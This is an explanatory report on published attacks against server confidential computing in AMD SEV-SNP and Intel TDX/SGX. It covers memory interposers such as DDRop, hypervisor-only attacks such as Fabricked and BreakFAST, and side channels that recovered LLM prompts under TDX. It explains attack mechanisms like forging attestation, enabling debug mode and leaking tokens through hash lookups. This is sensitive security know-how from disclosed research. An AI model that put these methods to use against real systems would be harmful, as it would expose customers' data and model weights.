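Server TEEs restrict memory access to stop hostile software, and encrypt memory to stop physical attacks (Wilke, 2025, doctoral thesis). On AMD servers, the main restriction is a table recording who owns each page, which stops a hypervisor from swapping one encrypted page for another or restoring an old copy.

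The ownership table identifies pages by address, so it relies on each address leading to a different location in the memory chips. BadRAM broke that assumption by changing the size that a memory module reports to the processor when a server starts, so that the module appeared to have more memory than it did. The surplus addresses led to locations that already had an address, which is known as aliasing. The hypervisor could then reach a CVM's page through its second address, which the ownership table did not associate with the CVM. The attack required about $10 of equipment and one-time physical access to the module.

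The researchers used aliases to break SEV-SNP's attestation. A customer's trust in the attestation report depends on the CVM's measurement, which AMD's security processor encrypts and keeps in a page of main memory. The ownership table prevents the hypervisor from changing that page, but an alias lets the hypervisor write to it anyway. Because the encryption provides no freshness, the hypervisor can then restore ciphertext it saved earlier.

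Intel's servers already had defences against aliasing. The counter tree had also been catching changes made through aliases, so when Intel gave it up, Johnson and colleagues described two replacements. The first is the ownership bit that the processor stores with each line of memory. If SGX software reads a line that ordinary software has written, the system treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The bit can't detect an alias when both addresses lie inside the protected area, since both then carry the same mark. Johnson and colleagues wrote that "there is no hardware we can add" to detect that kind of alias while the machine is running, so the second replacement is a check for aliases that Intel's firmware runs once, at startup.

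AMD responded to BadRAM by adding its own startup check. According to Asad and colleagues, attestation reports now show whether the check was completed, so a customer can withhold secrets from a machine that has not completed it. This was an improvement that went beyond AMD's promises, which exclude most physical attacks. But a startup check cannot find an alias that appears later, a doubt that De Meulemeester and colleagues raised when presenting BadRAM in May 2025.

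### Battering RAM

Four months later, some of the same researchers showed that the doubt was justified. Battering RAM uses an interposer costing less than $50 that passes signals through unchanged while the server starts and the firmware looks for aliases. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying that it passes "all trust checks" and then, "with just a flip of a switch", begins redirecting protected addresses to places the attacker controls.

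The consequences differed between Intel and AMD because they assign encryption keys differently. All SGX programs on an Intel machine share one key, so an attacker can run an SGX program, redirect its memory accesses to another program's data, and have the processor decrypt that data. This let the researchers read and write any SGX program's memory in plaintext, and Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use the method against attestation keys. AMD gives each CVM a separate key, so data redirected from another CVM would decrypt to noise. The attack on AMD again exploited the missing freshness. It bypassed AMD's new startup check and let the researchers undermine attestation and add backdoors to a CVM.

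KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, said the attack leaves no trace. Intel, AMD and Arm replied that physical attacks are out of scope for their products. The researchers argued that a proper defence would require redesigning the memory encryption.

In its notice, Intel recommended its optional integrity mode as a defense against aliasing, but the Intel servers affected by Battering RAM, third-generation Xeons, do not offer that mode. The attack works only on the older DDR4 memory. Intel also said in the notice that Fortanix, a company that sells confidential computing software, had separately reported a potential attack that uses an interposer to replay old data, which an authentication code does not detect.

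### Intel's two integrity modes

TDX runs in one of two modes, which Intel (2026) calls logical integrity and cryptographic integrity. Logical integrity, the default, uses an ownership bit similar to the one in SGX. The processor sets the bit to 1 when it writes a line with a key reserved for TDX, and to 0 for any other write. As in SGX, ordinary software gets only a fixed pattern when it reads a line marked 1. If a CVM reads a line marked 0, the processor returns the fixed pattern and flags the data as corrupt.

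The bit provides limited integrity protection. It shows that something running under TDX wrote the line, but not which CVM wrote it or when. If one CVM writes to another's memory, the bit is still 1 and the processor decrypts whatever is there.

Cryptographic integrity adds the authentication code, which is 28 or 29 bits long (Intel's paper gives both figures). The code covers the ciphertext, the ownership bit and the tweak, which depends on both the address and the CVM's key. The processor can therefore detect changed data, a line copied from another address, and a line written under another CVM's key, but not an old line returned to its original address, because the code contains no counter.

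The mode uses no additional memory bandwidth, because the processor stores the code in space reserved in server memory for error correction. This leaves less space for correcting errors, which Intel says reduces the machine's reliability. A cloud provider therefore has an ordinary commercial reason to leave the mode off.

### DDRop and the discarded writes

DDR5, the memory in current servers, uses a new command format that makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can replay old data on DDR5 without redirecting anything. The attack uses an interposer that makes chosen write commands look faulty, so the memory module discards them. The interposer also keeps the module's error warning from reaching the processor. The old ciphertext stays in memory, and the processor later reads it as the current value.

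Intel had considered a similar attack, in which hostile software changes the settings of a memory module so that writes do not persist. In 2021 Johnson and colleagues listed it among the attacks that the old SGX design stopped. Intel's firmware now locks the memory configuration before it enables confidential computing. DDRop has much the same effect but acts on the wires, where the lock does not apply.

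The $159 covers the parts for one device when ordered in a batch of ten, but not the labour of designing and assembling it. The researchers, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, have published the design, so others could skip most of that work. The device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the bus down, which an alert operator might notice. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the server's startup firmware, and a few minutes with the hardware (a later section discusses who could get this access). After that, the attack runs entirely in software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe the attack as the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

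On TDX, the researchers targeted the page tables, which translate the addresses a CVM uses into physical memory addresses. Intel's software module controls these tables instead of the hypervisor, and stores them in main memory, encrypted with the key of the CVM they belong to.

The attacker first starts their own CVM. When that CVM needs another page table, the module prepares one by filling a page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page keeps older ciphertext that the attacker prepared. The processor decrypts it into valid entries that the attacker chose. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time. The attacker's CVM can then reach any physical address in the server, including the records in which the module keeps each CVM's settings and measurement. The attack doesn't require a software bug in the victim's CVM.

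### Switching a victim to debug mode

TDX has a debug mode that lets the hypervisor read a CVM's memory in plaintext so that developers can find faults. A single bit in the CVM's settings records whether this mode is on, and it is off for CVMs that handle real data. The researchers used their own CVM to overwrite the part of the victim's settings that contains this bit.

The attacker can't just write a 1 to the debug bit, because the two CVMs have different keys. Whatever the attacker's CVM writes, the processor decrypts it with the victim's key and gets random-looking bits. Each attempt therefore has an even chance of setting the bit to 1. If the attempts are independent, seven of them give the attacker a better than 99% chance of success.

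Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor uses the normal debugging interface to get the victim's memory in plaintext. On an AI server, that would include any prompts or model weights the CVM was holding. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext of the settings. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status is unchanged.

Cryptographic integrity stops this attack. The overwritten settings have an authentication code computed with the attacker's key, so the processor detects the mismatch when it reads them. The researchers demonstrated both the debug attack and the reading of a victim's memory only under logical integrity.

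### Forging the measurement of the attacker's own machine

The other result could let a malicious CVM receive secrets meant for a legitimate workload. The attacker starts a CVM containing a back door, and the module records its measurement correctly. The attacker then uses the altered page tables to replace that measurement with that of the legitimate workload. When the CVM requests an attestation report, the module issues a valid one containing the false measurement.

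A key-release service would accept this forged report, as it would those forged in TEE.fail, and send the key for the weights to the attacker's CVM. Unlike in TEE.fail, the attacker does not obtain Intel's signing key and can forge reports only on servers fitted with the device. But Intel also has no stolen key to revoke.

Cryptographic integrity does not help here. The attacker's CVM writes to its own records with its own key, so the processor computes a correct authentication code for the false measurement. The stale page table's code is also correct, because the processor computed it when it wrote that ciphertext.

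| Attack on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the memory bus (TEE.fail) | Works | Works |
| Switching another customer's CVM to debug mode (DDRop) | Works | Blocked |
| Forging the measurement of the attacker's own CVM (DDRop) | Works | Works |

A customer with a choice should still ask for cryptographic integrity, which protects a running CVM from being opened through the debug interface. Even with it, the attestation report is not reliable against an operator willing to install an interposer, and customers have little other evidence when deciding whether to send secrets.

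### AMD and the vendors' position

DDRop also works against SEV-SNP and server SGX. De Meulemeester and colleagues say it can interfere with AMD's protected virtual machines, a weaker claim than the two they make for TDX, and they describe forged attestation only on Intel. This difference should give AMD's customers little reassurance, because SEV-SNP's encryption also lacks freshness and Battering RAM had already undermined SEV-SNP's attestation on DDR4.

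The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies had considered TEE.fail out of scope, and the same position would exclude DDRop.

Asad and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that BadRAM and its successors confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model and that protecting the building is the host's job. De Meulemeester and colleagues object, much as Schneier did in response to the earlier attacks, that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. Excluding physical attacks was easier to accept when attacking the memory bus required a laboratory, but a provider can now do it with a $159 device and one short visit to the server.

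The BadRAM presentation names two remedies that would fix the cause. One is stronger cryptography with freshness guarantees, which the researchers say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer but limits how much memory a server can have and prevents its owner from adding more later.

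## What a malicious hypervisor can still do

The memory-bus attacks all require tampering with the server's hardware. The hypervisor already runs on every server, and SEV-SNP and TDX are meant to withstand it. Between 2024 and November 2026, however, researchers, many at ETH Zurich, published a series of attacks in which a malicious hypervisor defeats this protection with software alone. Most of the attacks affect AMD. In one, called Fabricked, the hypervisor took an average of 1.59 milliseconds to switch a running CVM into a mode that exposed all its memory. AMD has accepted these attacks, unlike the physical ones, as flaws and issued patches.

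### The powers that remain

A cloud provider needs a hypervisor to share a server among customers, so SEV-SNP and TDX leave the hypervisor most of its usual work and add a check on each part. The provider also supplies the boot firmware (UEFI, the successor to the BIOS), which prepares the chip before the hypervisor starts. Neither AMD nor Intel trusts this firmware.

| Power the operator keeps | Check in SEV-SNP | Check in TDX |
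|---|---|---|
| Scheduling: when a CVM runs and pauses | The processor encrypts the CVM's registers at each pause | Intel's software module saves the registers in encrypted memory |
| Interrupts: signals that a timer or device needs attention | Optional modes restrict which signals the hypervisor can send | The module blocks signals reserved for processor faults |
| Page placement: which physical memory a CVM gets | The ownership table | The module controls the CVM's page tables, and an ownership bit marks each line of memory |
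| Devices: what network cards, disks and GPUs can reach | The circuit between devices and memory consults the ownership table | The hardware stops ordinary devices from using TDX encryption keys |
| Boot firmware: how the chip's parts are connected | The security processor checks the settings before it enables SEV-SNP | Intel-signed code and routines built into the processor check the settings |

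Some of these powers help an attacker even when the check works. For example, a hypervisor can pause a CVM after every instruction, which makes it easier to infer secrets from timing.

### The Reverse Map Table

AMD calls the ownership table the Reverse Map Table. It has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory that virtual machines may use. One terabyte contains 268 million such pages, so the table has to be in main memory.

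On AMD servers, the hypervisor controls the page tables that map addresses inside a virtual machine to physical pages. The Reverse Map Table works in the other direction, recording each physical page's owner and the address where the owner should find the page. According to *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), the owner can be the hypervisor, a virtual machine or the security processor's firmware.

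*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) describes how the processor uses the table. The processor first translates an address through the page tables, then looks up the resulting physical page in the table. It allows the access only if the running machine owns the page and the address matches the one on record. Suppose a CVM keeps its current settings at address 5 and an old copy at address 9. A hypervisor could edit the page tables so that address 5 leads to the old copy. The processor would find that this page belongs at address 9 and raise a fault.

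The hypervisor could also replace the page at address 5 with another. To prevent this, software inside the CVM must explicitly accept each page before using it. It has not accepted the replacement page, so the CVM gets an exception when it touches it.

Devices can read and write memory without going through the processor cores. Their requests pass through a circuit called the IOMMU, which checks the same table and blocks access to any page the hypervisor does not own.

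The hypervisor can change the table's entries only with a special instruction or through a request to the security processor. Only the security processor can make certain changes. The table also contains entries for the memory it occupies, and these stop the hypervisor from writing to the table directly. If those entries are wrong when SEV-SNP starts, the hypervisor can rewrite all the others.

### False signals to the guest

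An interrupt makes a processor stop what it is doing and run a piece of the operating system called a handler. Operating system developers assumed that interrupts come from trustworthy hardware. In a CVM they can come from the hypervisor, which needs to send them so that the CVM can use its timers, disks and network.

In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich published two attacks based on this, Heckler and WeSee. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reports that in Heckler the hypervisor injects interrupts to alter a CVM's data and the order in which its programs run. Heckler works on both SEV-SNP and TDX, and exploits interrupt handlers that change the running program's registers. Linux, for example, kept an interrupt that old programs use to request a service from the kernel. Its handler reads the request from a register and writes the result back to it. If the hypervisor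 sends this interrupt at the wrong moment, a program that made no request continues with a changed value in that register. The researchers used this to get past the password checks in OpenSSH, a remote login program, and sudo, which grants administrator rights.

WeSee exploits the "VMM communication exception", which exists only on AMD's protected machines. The processor normally raises it when a CVM needs something from the hypervisor, such as data from a device. The CVM's handler then copies the necessary register values to a shared page and copies the hypervisor's answer back. If the hypervisor raises the exception itself, the handler can copy out values that the program did not mean to share or accept values that the program did not request. WeSee used this to read and change kernel memory and run arbitrary code inside a CVM.

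Neither attack breaks the encryption or the ownership table, because the CVM's own software moves the data. The fix is also largely in that software. Linux developers have added checks to the code that handles both signals, so customers need a recent kernel in their software image. They can confirm that a CVM started with one because the measurement covers the kernel.

### Moving pages to learn what they contain

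A hypervisor sometimes has to move a CVM's pages, for instance to gather scattered free memory into one large block. On AMD servers, the security processor copies the pages and re-encrypts them for their new addresses. The ciphertext depends on the address, so someone who reads encrypted memory normally can't tell which pages contain the same data.

*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) showed how page moves undo that protection. The hypervisor has three functions for moving pages, and each re-encrypts the data deterministically. It can move two pages to the same physical address, one after the other, and compare the ciphertexts. If the ciphertexts match at a given 16-byte block, the two pages hold the same data there.

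An attacker can use this to read memory if they know what one of the blocks contains. They might get chosen values into the CVM by sending them over the network, then compare each with a secret. An unknown block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but if the attacker already knows 15 of its 16 bytes, only 256 possibilities remain.

The Heracles attack needs no interposer, but Zen 5's optional ciphertext hiding blocks it. A customer worried only about the hypervisor should therefore ask for ciphertext hiding. Servers with older AMD chips remain exposed unless the operator restricts page moves.

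### A table that must protect itself

The ownership table protects all the relevant memory, including its own, but until the table exists, nothing protects the memory that will hold it. At startup, the hypervisor reserves this memory, and the security processor then fills in the first entries. In their paper on RMPocalypse, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) found that the hypervisor could still write to the table during this setup, and that a single 8-byte write was enough to compromise it.

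*RMPocalypse* (2025) reports that the attack defeated all of SEV-SNP's guarantees on every generation of AMD processor that supported it (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). AMD published a notice about the flaw, CVE-2025-0033, on October 13, 2025, according to server maker Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101419* (2025) describes the flaw as a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two actions happens first.

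Cybersecurity Help rated the flaw as low severity. That is reasonable for an ordinary server, where anyone able to exploit it already controls the hypervisor and can read everything. But the rating is a poor guide for the owner of a CVM, who is paying for protection from whoever controls the hypervisor.

### Fabricked

RMPocalypse depended on writing to the table at the right moment. In Fabricked, the hypervisor prevents the security processor's writes from arriving at all.

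Modern server processors consist of several smaller pieces of silicon. AMD connects them with the Infinity Fabric, an interconnect that carries requests between the processor cores, the memory controllers and the devices. Devices have addresses just as memory does, so the interconnect needs rules for where to send each request. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, worked out who sets these rules:

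1. The security processor starts before anything else on the chip. It sets the rules for memory and protects them from later changes.
2. It wakes one of the main processor cores, which runs the boot firmware.
3. The boot firmware sets the rules for devices. AMD leaves this to the motherboard maker's firmware because that company knows which devices are on the board.
4. The boot firmware asks the security processor to lock the device rules, then hands over to the operating system.
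5. The hypervisor asks the security processor to enable SEV-SNP, and the security processor writes the ownership table into memory.

Nobody verifies the boot firmware in step 3. The researchers confirmed this by installing modified firmware on a server motherboard. The machine booted and SEV-SNP still switched on. They then made the firmware skip the request to lock the device rules, and the security processor enabled SEV-SNP without checking for the lock.

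Leaving device rules open should not matter much, because SEV-SNP keeps nothing important on devices. But the researchers found that the interconnect does not treat every request for memory alike. If a device rule covers addresses that belong to memory, the result depends on where the request comes from:

| Source of the request | Rules applied first | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor cores | Memory rules | The request reaches memory as normal |
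| Security processor | Device rules | The request goes to the device named in the rule |
| IOMMU, reading the ownership table | Device rules | The same, so the IOMMU reads something other than the table |

The attacker therefore adds a device rule that routes the ownership table's addresses to a place where no device responds. When the security processor fills in the table, the interconnect discards the writes, so the memory keeps whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand. Initialization finishes without an error, and the hypervisor then restores the normal rules.

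The attacker now controls the entries that should have protected the ownership table, so the hypervisor can write to the table and change the owner of any page. It still can't decrypt a CVM's memory itself, because it has no access to the encryption keys. To get the memory decrypted, it targets the guest context page, the encrypted page where the security processor keeps each CVM's measurement. The page also holds a debug bit like the one in TDX, and only the ownership table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it.

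As in DDRop, the hypervisor repeatedly overwrites the encrypted block containing the debug bit until debug mode turns on. In 1,006 trials, Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 attempts on average and never more than 21. The hypervisor could then use the security processor to decrypt or write to any of the CVM's memory. The CVM could not detect the failed attempts or the switch to debug mode. The attacker can wait until the customer has checked a report requested at the start, which would show debug mode off.

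The researchers also forged attestation much as BadRAM had, by copying a harmless CVM's saved measurement into an altered CVM's records, and they succeeded in every attempt.

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on August 3, 2025. AMD sent patched firmware for its main server processors to server makers between November 26 and December 15, 2025. Its notice, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, was published on April 14, 2026, and assigns the vulnerability CVE-2025-54510. The researchers tested only a Zen 5 chip, the EPYC 9135. AMD's summary refers only to "some Zen 5-based products", but the same notice lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4, so a cautious customer would assume that those chips need them.

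AMD rated Fabricked's severity 5.9 out of 10. It counted serious harm to the integrity of CVMs but none to their confidentiality, even though the researchers showed that an attacker could read all of a CVM's memory.

### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

The same group went on to find three more attacks on the settings around AMD's security processor. None of them requires physical access.

BreakFAST uses the security processor's privileges to attack the CVM. Small components inside the chip, such as the one that manages power, each respond to a range of addresses, and Giersfeld and colleagues found that the hypervisor could move a component's range so that it overlapped memory. The hypervisor could not change the most sensitive settings in these components directly, because requests on the chip carry one of eight privilege levels and the hypervisor's have the lowest. The security processor's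 requests have the highest, even when it is doing a routine job for the hypervisor. The hypervisor therefore had it perform an ordinary operation on what looked like a page of memory, and the write went to a component's settings instead.

BreakFAST sends the security processor's writes somewhere harmful, whereas Fabricked makes them disappear. The researchers used those writes to take control of the internal network that configures the whole chip, then turned off the IOMMU's protection of CVM memory, so any device under the hypervisor's control could read and write that memory. They again enabled debug mode and forged attestation, with a 100% success rate, in 1 to 25 milliseconds. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), on the site where the ETH Zurich group publishes these attacks, says the attacker needs only hypervisor privileges. The attack does not require altered boot firmware, so an intruder who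 takes over a running host could attempt it.

AMD (2026) assigned BreakFAST two identifiers, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972. It rated the severity of the second at 8.5 and warned that an attacker might be able to run code on the security processor, which would also endanger the keys the processor uses for attestation.

The Staleus attack exploits the processor's caches, which hold recent copies of data from memory. The hardware normally ensures that every part of the chip sees the latest copy. According to XCA's *Staleus* (2026), a hypervisor could turn this off for the security processor alone. The security processor then reads old values from memory while the main cores hold newer ones, and an old cached value can later overwrite what the security processor has written. The attacker uses this to alter a CVM's records. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates the flaw (CVE-2025-54509)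 at only 4.0 and says exploiting it requires precise timing. *Staleus* reports success every time, which suggests the timing is not much of an obstacle.

Mior also attacks SEV-SNP during startup. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes from memory to a device. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team used a graphics card's memory. The researchers believe that the security processor reads values back to check them, and the card could return them, unlike the empty address in Fabricked. Startup finished normally, but part of the real ownership table remained unset, including the entry that protects the table itself. The debug attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, and ciphertext hiding did not prevent it.

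The attacker also needs altered boot firmware and a suitable device on the PCIe bus. The second requirement is not hard to meet on an AI server, because its accelerator cards are already on that bus, but the researchers did not test such a server.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Chips confirmed by the researchers | Main fixes sent to server makers | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
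| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Zen 5 | November–December 2025 | April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4, Zen 5 | November–December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4, Zen 5 | November–December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a PCIe device | Zen 5 | Planned for December 2026 | November 2026 |

The security processor firmware in which AMD addresses Mior is dated August 12, 2026. The date in the table is for the wider package that server makers build into their own updates. The researchers consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no equipment to test them.

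### What a patch can fix

AMD's patches close specific gaps. AMD attributes Fabricked to a missing check for the lock, and the researchers agree that a lock would stop the attack, provided the security processor then rechecks which addresses belong to memory. Both BreakFAST identifiers refer to settings that AMD had left unlocked. AMD released its first patch for Fabricked less than four months after the attack was reported, without changing the chip.

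The arrangement that produced these gaps is harder to patch. On an ordinary server, the boot firmware and hypervisor are trusted, so it makes sense for them to configure the interconnect. Confidential computing treats both as hostile but leaves them much of that control. XCA argues that the settings span dozens of components and that nobody can exhaustively test or formally verify how they interact. It concludes that confidential computing needs a new approach to interconnects.

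Mior is good evidence for this view. It corrupts the same table at the same stage as Fabricked, but the researchers say it is a separate flaw, unrelated to the Fabricked fix. Similar mistakes have turned up elsewhere on AMD's chips. In StackWarp, an attack by researchers at the German security centre CISPA, the hypervisor set an undocumented bit that controls how the processor executes instructions. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, this could corrupt the stack pointer of a CVM sharing the same processor core. A program uses the stack pointer to keep its place. SecurityWeek reports that the team reconstructed a private RSA key and ran code in a virtual machine's kernel. AMD (2026) disclosed in February that a privileged attacker might also be able to switch on a debugging interface in the chip. AMD has patched both this flaw and the one used in StackWarp.

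Two other weaknesses seem likely to outlast the current patches. The first is that the guest context page is encrypted but has no integrity check of its own. Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior start differently, but all end with the attacker changing a CVM's debug setting or measurement. If the security processor could detect changes to that page, a failure of the ownership table would do less damage. The second weakness is the order in which the interconnect applies its rules. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether this order was a hardware bug or intended, or whether correcting it would take a new generation of processors.

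Patching also depends on the operator, the party the customer is trying to guard against. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers, "who may be the attackers", must learn of a flaw before their customers do in order to install the fix. Server makers had the Fabricked patch for more than four months before AMD's public notice. During that time, a skilled operator could have compared the old and new firmware and worked out what had changed.

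Customers can sometimes check whether the operator has installed a patch. For Fabricked, AMD lists the minimum firmware version that should appear in an attestation report, so a key-release service can reject anything older. AMD's notice on BreakFAST also gave such values until the company removed them on September 24, 2026. Customers may now have to rely on the operator to tell them whether a server has that fix.

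### Intel's record

TDX must also withstand malicious boot firmware. Schlüter and colleagues explain that Intel relies on signed code and checks that run on the main processor, not on a separate security processor. This protects TDX from Staleus, which works by giving the security processor a different view of memory from the main cores. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, examined what malicious boot firmware could do to TDX and found no weaknesses.

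AMD's list of flaws is longer than Intel's partly because outsiders can examine AMD's design more easily. AMD has published the source code of some of its security firmware and of the code that sets up its chips, and the Fabricked researchers used both. They had at first considered Intel's interconnect as well, but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. Project Zero said the lack of specifications and source code made Intel's TDX hard to evaluate. BreakFAST leaves open whether Intel's chips have a similar problem.

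TDX is also open to some of the same attacks from outside the interconnect. Heckler and DDRop both affected it, though De Meulemeester and colleagues needed an interposer for DDRop. Fewer software attacks are known against TDX, which is a point in Intel's favour but weak evidence that an operator could not find one.

### Hypervisors taken over from outside

Intruders, as well as the operator's own staff, might misuse a hypervisor. SecurityWeek's report on StackWarp mentions both rogue employees and sophisticated intruders in the provider's systems, but considers such an attack unlikely in practice. An intruder might also come from a virtual machine rented on the same server.

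In 2026, researchers showed that a virtual machine on a commercial cloud could read its host's memory. They used a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security had found. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers could read about 127 GB of host memory from inside their own virtual machine at DigitalOcean. On a shared server, that could include other customers' data. On a separate machine of their own, they also changed the host kernel's memory.

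The flaw affected only AMD servers that let customers run virtual machines inside their virtual machines. When one of these inner machines was reset, KVM kept using the address of a page table whose memory it had already released. The outer machine could fill that memory with its own entries to reach any page on the host. A 2022 security patch had introduced the error, which went unnoticed for almost four years. KVM's maintainers learned of it on October 21, 2026, and merged a fix on November 2. Many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed were not vulnerable because they had not enabled nested virtual machines.

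No one has reported use of the flaw outside research, but no guidance exists for detecting past attempts either. The case shows that a serious flaw can remain for years in software that many providers use, and that a customer may have reason to distrust a hypervisor even when they trust the company that runs it. A single case doesn't show how often intruders take over hypervisors.

Confidential computing would have helped the other customers on that server, because this flaw alone would not have let an intruder read or alter a CVM's private pages. But an intruder who then took control of the host's kernel would have the hypervisor's powers. On a server without the 2025 patches, those powers would be enough to carry out BreakFAST or Staleus. Fabricked and Mior would be harder, because the intruder would also have to replace the boot firmware and restart the machine without the operator noticing.

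## Leakage of prompts and model weights through shared hardware

A hypervisor that cannot read a CVM's memory can still find out which parts of that memory the CVM uses, and when. The attacks in this section exploit side channels in hardware that the CVM shares with the hypervisor and, unlike those in the previous section, mostly leave the CVM's isolation intact. In 2026 researchers used such side channels to reconstruct prompts sent to language models running under Intel TDX, and recovered more than half of their test prompts exactly. Model weights are much harder to copy this way because there is so much more data, but the keys that protect them are small enough to be an easier target.

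### Caches and page faults

Memory encryption hides the data stored at an address but not the addresses a program uses, and these often depend on the data. An observer may therefore be able to infer some of the data from the addresses, just as someone who sees which page of a dictionary a reader opens can guess the word.

A hypervisor can cause page faults to find out which pages of memory a CVM accesses. When a program accesses a 4-kilobyte page that is unavailable, the processor raises a page fault and passes control to the hypervisor to supply the page. On AMD's chips, the hypervisor can make a page unavailable by editing the page tables. On Intel's, it has to call the TDX software module to block the page. The module offers this function because providers need it to move a running virtual machine to another server.

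*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) uses the blocking function to record which memory pages a CVM uses, and in what order. The hypervisor blocks a whole region of the CVM's memory and lets the CVM run. When the CVM tries to access a page there, the resulting fault identifies the page. The hypervisor unblocks only that page, resumes the CVM, and blocks the page again when the CVM moves to another.

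A page can hold dozens of separate items, so the researchers narrowed the search using the processor's caches, which store data in 64-byte lines. If the hypervisor tries to read a line of a CVM's memory, TDX returns a fixed pattern, but the hypervisor can time the attempt. In the tests, a read took about 350 clock cycles if the CVM had not touched the line. On one processor, it took at least 150 cycles more if the CVM had read the line, and longer still if the CVM had written to it. The delay arises because Intel's caches can't hold the same line under two encryption keys, so the processor must first remove the CVM's copy.

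AMD's chips have a similar conflict between the encrypted and decrypted copies of a cache line. Giner, Neela and Gruss used it for a cache attack on SEV-SNP in *Cohere+Reload*. Other researchers have spied on CVMs through the features that let a hypervisor divide up the cache and measure memory traffic. AMD responded in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* that it considers these techniques out of scope.

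### Stepping through a program

Because the hypervisor schedules the CVM, it can set a timer to interrupt the CVM after a single instruction, check the caches, and then let the CVM run one more instruction. Researchers call this single-stepping, and a tool named SEV-Step does it on AMD's chips.

Intel tried to prevent single-stepping in TDX. When the TDX module detects suspiciously frequent interrupts, it lets the CVM run a random number of instructions before the hypervisor regains control. According to Hornetz and colleagues, researchers evaded the original timing-based check by slowing the processor's clock. Intel then switched to counting instructions.

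*TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) describes how to defeat the new check. All the CVMs on a processor core get their random numbers from the same generator, so an attacker can run their own CVM on that core, use it to work out the generator's state, and predict how far the victim will run. The researchers stepped through a CVM with more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than without Intel's countermeasure.

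Single-stepping takes about 3.7 milliseconds per instruction, so a million instructions would take about an hour. A processor core normally runs that many in under a millisecond, so a customer could detect the attack with a simple time limit on each task. Hornetz and colleagues, who did not need single-stepping for their own attack, report that Intel plans a fix.

### How a lookup identifies a word

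Language models work with numbered tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before the model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each token's number in a table. In llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, this table is a hash map. A public formula assigns each token's text to a bucket, which has a short list of entries scattered around memory. The tokenizer goes through the list until it finds a match.

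Hornetz and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "Hello" and " World". The table below shows the lookup of "Hello". The marker page is a page that the program happens to use after every lookup, so the hypervisor can use it to separate one lookup from the next.

| What the tokenizer does | What the hypervisor records |
|---|---|
| Finishes the previous lookup | Marker page |
| Computes that "Hello" belongs in bucket 2,813 and checks the first entry there, "PAINT" | A page, and the line that holds "PAINT" |
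| Checks the next entry, "Hello", and stops | Another page, and two neighbouring lines that hold "Hello" and "fection" |
| Finishes the lookup | Marker page |

The hypervisor sees only addresses, but it has already worked out which entry is stored at each one. The tokenizer touched the lines holding "Hello" and "fection", so the hypervisor must determine which of the two was the match. The public formula assigns "PAINT" and "Hello" to bucket 2,813 and "fection" to bucket 1,712, so a search that passed through "PAINT" must have ended at "Hello". The next lookup passes through "_Gener" and "thereum" and ends at "_World", where the underscore stands for a space. The hypervisor has now recovered both words without decrypting anything.

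A real trace is noisier because the tokenizer also tries fragments that are not in the vocabulary, and a failed search ends at the last entry in a bucket, which looks like a match. But the trace also contains stretches where the correct tokens follow one another in order. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick these out.

### What TDXRay recovered

Hornetz and colleagues ran llama.cpp in a CVM with one processor core and 8 GB of memory, on an Intel Xeon 6736P. They tested two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, each with a billion parameters. The CVM processed 500 one-sentence questions, each only once. The researchers scored the recovered text P′ against the original prompt P:

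similarity = 1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|)

Here d is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the bars mean length. In a separate test, the prompts were 500 made-up personal profiles, and a secret counted as recovered only if every character was right.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
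| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with full payment card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Average time to tokenize a question while under observation | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

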